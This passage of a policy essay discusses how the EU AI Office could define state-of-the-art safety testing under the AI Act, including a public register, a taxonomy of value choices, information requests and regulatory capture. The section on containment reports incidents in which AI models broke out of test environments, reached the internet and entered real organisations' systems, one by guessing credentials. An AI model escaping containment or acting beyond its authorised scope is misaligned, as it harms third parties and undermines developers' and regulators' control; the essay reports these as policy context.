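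A method is also hard to verify if its test questions are secret. The Future Society suggests partial disclosure and secure channels for researchers to send evidence to the AI Office. Officials could then check the method, but other researchers would have to take part of it on trust.

### Keeping the answer up to date

A list of approved methods would soon be out of date, so the memo also proposes a process for updating it:

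1. The Office and others look for gaps in current practice, for instance after a new kind of risk appears.
2. Developers, academics or anyone else work on a gap and share their evidence with the AI Office.
3. The AI Office assesses the method against the three tests, with help from its Scientific Panel where necessary, and announces any change.

The announcements would go into a public register of the current state of the art, with restricted access to sensitive details. An engineer at a small firm could look up an accepted biology test there instead of reviewing the literature, and outsiders could see which methods they have to improve on. In the short term, a taskforce of companies that have signed the Code can pass the announcements on to developers. The other recommendations are guidance on judging how well a method works, a formal role for the Panel in disputed cases, and regular use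 of existing expert networks.

The Panel gives the AI Office more expertise than its own staff can offer. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the Panel's 60 independent experts in June, for two-year terms. Their expertise includes evaluation methods and systemic risks. But 60 part-time advisers would have to cover everything from virology to loss of control, and developers release new models every few months.

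A register would also give the AI Office more power, because each new entry could raise the minimum requirements for every signatory without a vote. A company might find during testing that its method had become obsolete. The Office could deal with that by giving developers a few months to adopt each new method. The lack of a vote would matter less if the register covered only methods, on which experts have more to contribute, and left decisions about acceptable risk to bodies with a democratic mandate.

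### Making companies show their value choices

The three tests can help identify a good way to measure biological risk, but they can't determine how much of it the public should accept. Martino Lena starts from this second kind of question and thinks it "overly optimistic" to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology moves so fast. Lena therefore proposes a public taxonomy of value choices, which would require disclosure of those choices without dictating them.

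The taxonomy could follow the Code's own stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Martino Lena thinks officials could write a first version from documents companies have already published. Each company now mostly decides which of its judgements are worth reporting. With a common list, the Office could also spot companies that are consistent outliers.

The register and the taxonomy would suit different parts of the engineer's biology test:

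| Part of the test | A register could specify | A company would still have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A version that doesn't refuse | Why it used another version, if it did |
| Questions | Which test is currently best | Which attackers it had in mind |
| Threshold | How to calculate the uncertainty in a score | Why it set the limit at 60% |
| Release | What evidence to collect | Why the benefits justify the remaining risk |

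Companies can satisfy a disclosure requirement with empty phrases. A developer could write that it "balanced safety and access" at every point on the list. To prevent this, the Office would need to ask for the option chosen, the main alternative and the reason for rejecting that alternative. Even then, a company could clearly disclose a reckless choice. Martino Lena's proposal makes such a choice easier to challenge, but somebody still needs the power to overrule it.

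### What the AI Office has started to ask

A regulator can make vague terms somewhat more specific by asking questions before anyone writes a standard. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

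*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office's requests for information, which Virkkunen described in October, covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Article 55 doesn't mention test environments. An engineer can now reasonably infer that the Office thinks containment matters, but still doesn't know how strong it has to be.

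The question had become urgent over the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the model had guessed credentials it believed were within the scope of the test.

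OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. As of 6 December the Commission had not confirmed this. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

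### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The case may depend on the Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority, because both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

A related dispute is whether the Act covers models that are never released to the public. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume such models are outside the Act. The question matters beyond this incident because developers increasingly use internal models to help build the next ones.

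If the exemption covers everything that happens in a test, the Act applies least at one of the most dangerous moments, when an engineer turns off a model's refusals and gives it hacking tools. If it covers very little, companies may face legal risk for experiments that reveal dangerous abilities, and some might run fewer of them. A middle reading would exempt the experiment but still require the developer to assess whether the model could escape. That seems the most sensible policy, but the Act's wording may not support it.

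A formal case could help settle this, though slowly. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a developer gets at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. The company could then go to court. The Commission can also accept binding promises, which might end a case sooner but would give other developers less guidance than a ruling on the exemption.

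The same regulation lets the Commission learn a great deal in the meantime. When it evaluates a model, it can demand access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that runs the model, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the Commission's testers are doing. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, had no legal right to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with developers in at least the previous twelve months. For each evaluation, it must choose a task, a number of attempts and a scoring method. If it publishes those choices, developers will probably treat them as a minimum.

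### Are AI evaluations already standards?

Companies and officials often talk about AI evaluations as though they were already standards. Abdu and Jacobs call this the "standards metaphor" and think it gives company-made tests an authority they haven't earned. NIST defines a standard as an "agreed-upon way to carry out a technical process". Subject experts develop it, and a recognised professional body typically approves it. In other industries, people first agree on a standard and then evaluate products against it. In AI, the evaluation often comes first and no agreed standard follows.

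If a car maker designs its own crash test, chooses the speed and publishes the result, buyers learn something about the car, but they can't tell whether the speed was too low. An agreed standard fixes the speed before the maker knows how its car will perform. AI developers can often choose among many benchmarks, including ones they wrote, and there is little agreement on which benchmark suits which purpose.

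Abdu and Jacobs also object that the metaphor changes who counts as an expert. OpenAI describes itself as leading in safety and cites its work on child safety, bias and elections as examples. If a test for election misinformation is treated as a standard, the people who built it start to seem like the right people to set the rules, even though skill at building such a test doesn't make anyone an authority on elections.

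The essay interprets public statements, so it doesn't establish how often policymakers have been misled. Its argument about procedure is more convincing. Bodies that write formal standards usually have rules on voting, balanced representation and opposing views, while a company can publish a benchmark on its own whenever it likes. Abdu and Jacobs want agreed standards to come before evaluations, and they want the procedures for both to represent the public interest. They don't think making evaluations more like standards would be enough, because it could also strengthen the impression that political choices are purely technical.

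Putting standards first is difficult in practice because a committee can't sensibly choose a threshold for a biology test until somebody has tried the test and seen what the scores mean. For frontier AI, standards and evaluations will probably have to develop together, with early evaluations clearly labelled as experiments.

### Premature rules, capture and false confidence

The main argument against writing procedures now is that the science is too young. Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that the testing of AI systems was "in its infancy" compared with that of aircraft and cars, and asked for funding for measurement research. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a way of delaying regulation and keeping industry experts in charge. It may well have that effect, but the claim about the science was also largely true. A threshold based on 2025 virology benchmarks would have overstated how much models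 helped novices in later laboratory work.

Waiting also leaves people unprotected for longer. Because Europe delayed its high-risk rules, loan applicants will get the Act's protection 16 months late. A provisional procedure might be a better compromise. A regulator could require every developer to run the same biology test for a year and report the results, without a pass mark, and then use the data to decide whether to set one. This wouldn't work for a risk so severe that a year of experiments would be too dangerous. In that case, a cautious provisional limit is easier to defend, even if it later turns out to be too strict.

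Another worry is capture, in which companies gain control of the body that is supposed to constrain them. Abdu and Jacobs cite research suggesting that powerful firms may push for complicated standards that smaller competitors can't afford, or fund the studies that committees rely on. AI developers are well placed to do this because they employ many of the experts. The EU's rules on outside experts' contracts and its new Advisory Forum offer some protection. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* reports that the forum has 174 members from academia, civil society and industry, and that its subjects include standardisation. But the forum only advises, and a charity with two staff can't attend as many meetings as a company with a policy department. Paying civil society groups for their time would help more than adding members.

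Finally, an official procedure could make people too confident. If a model passes a test on the public register, the company can advertise that it met the state of the art, and many readers will take this to mean the model is safe. Leaving the tests to companies doesn't avoid the problem, since they already publish reassuring results from their own tests. An official register could at least list the harms that each method doesn't measure.
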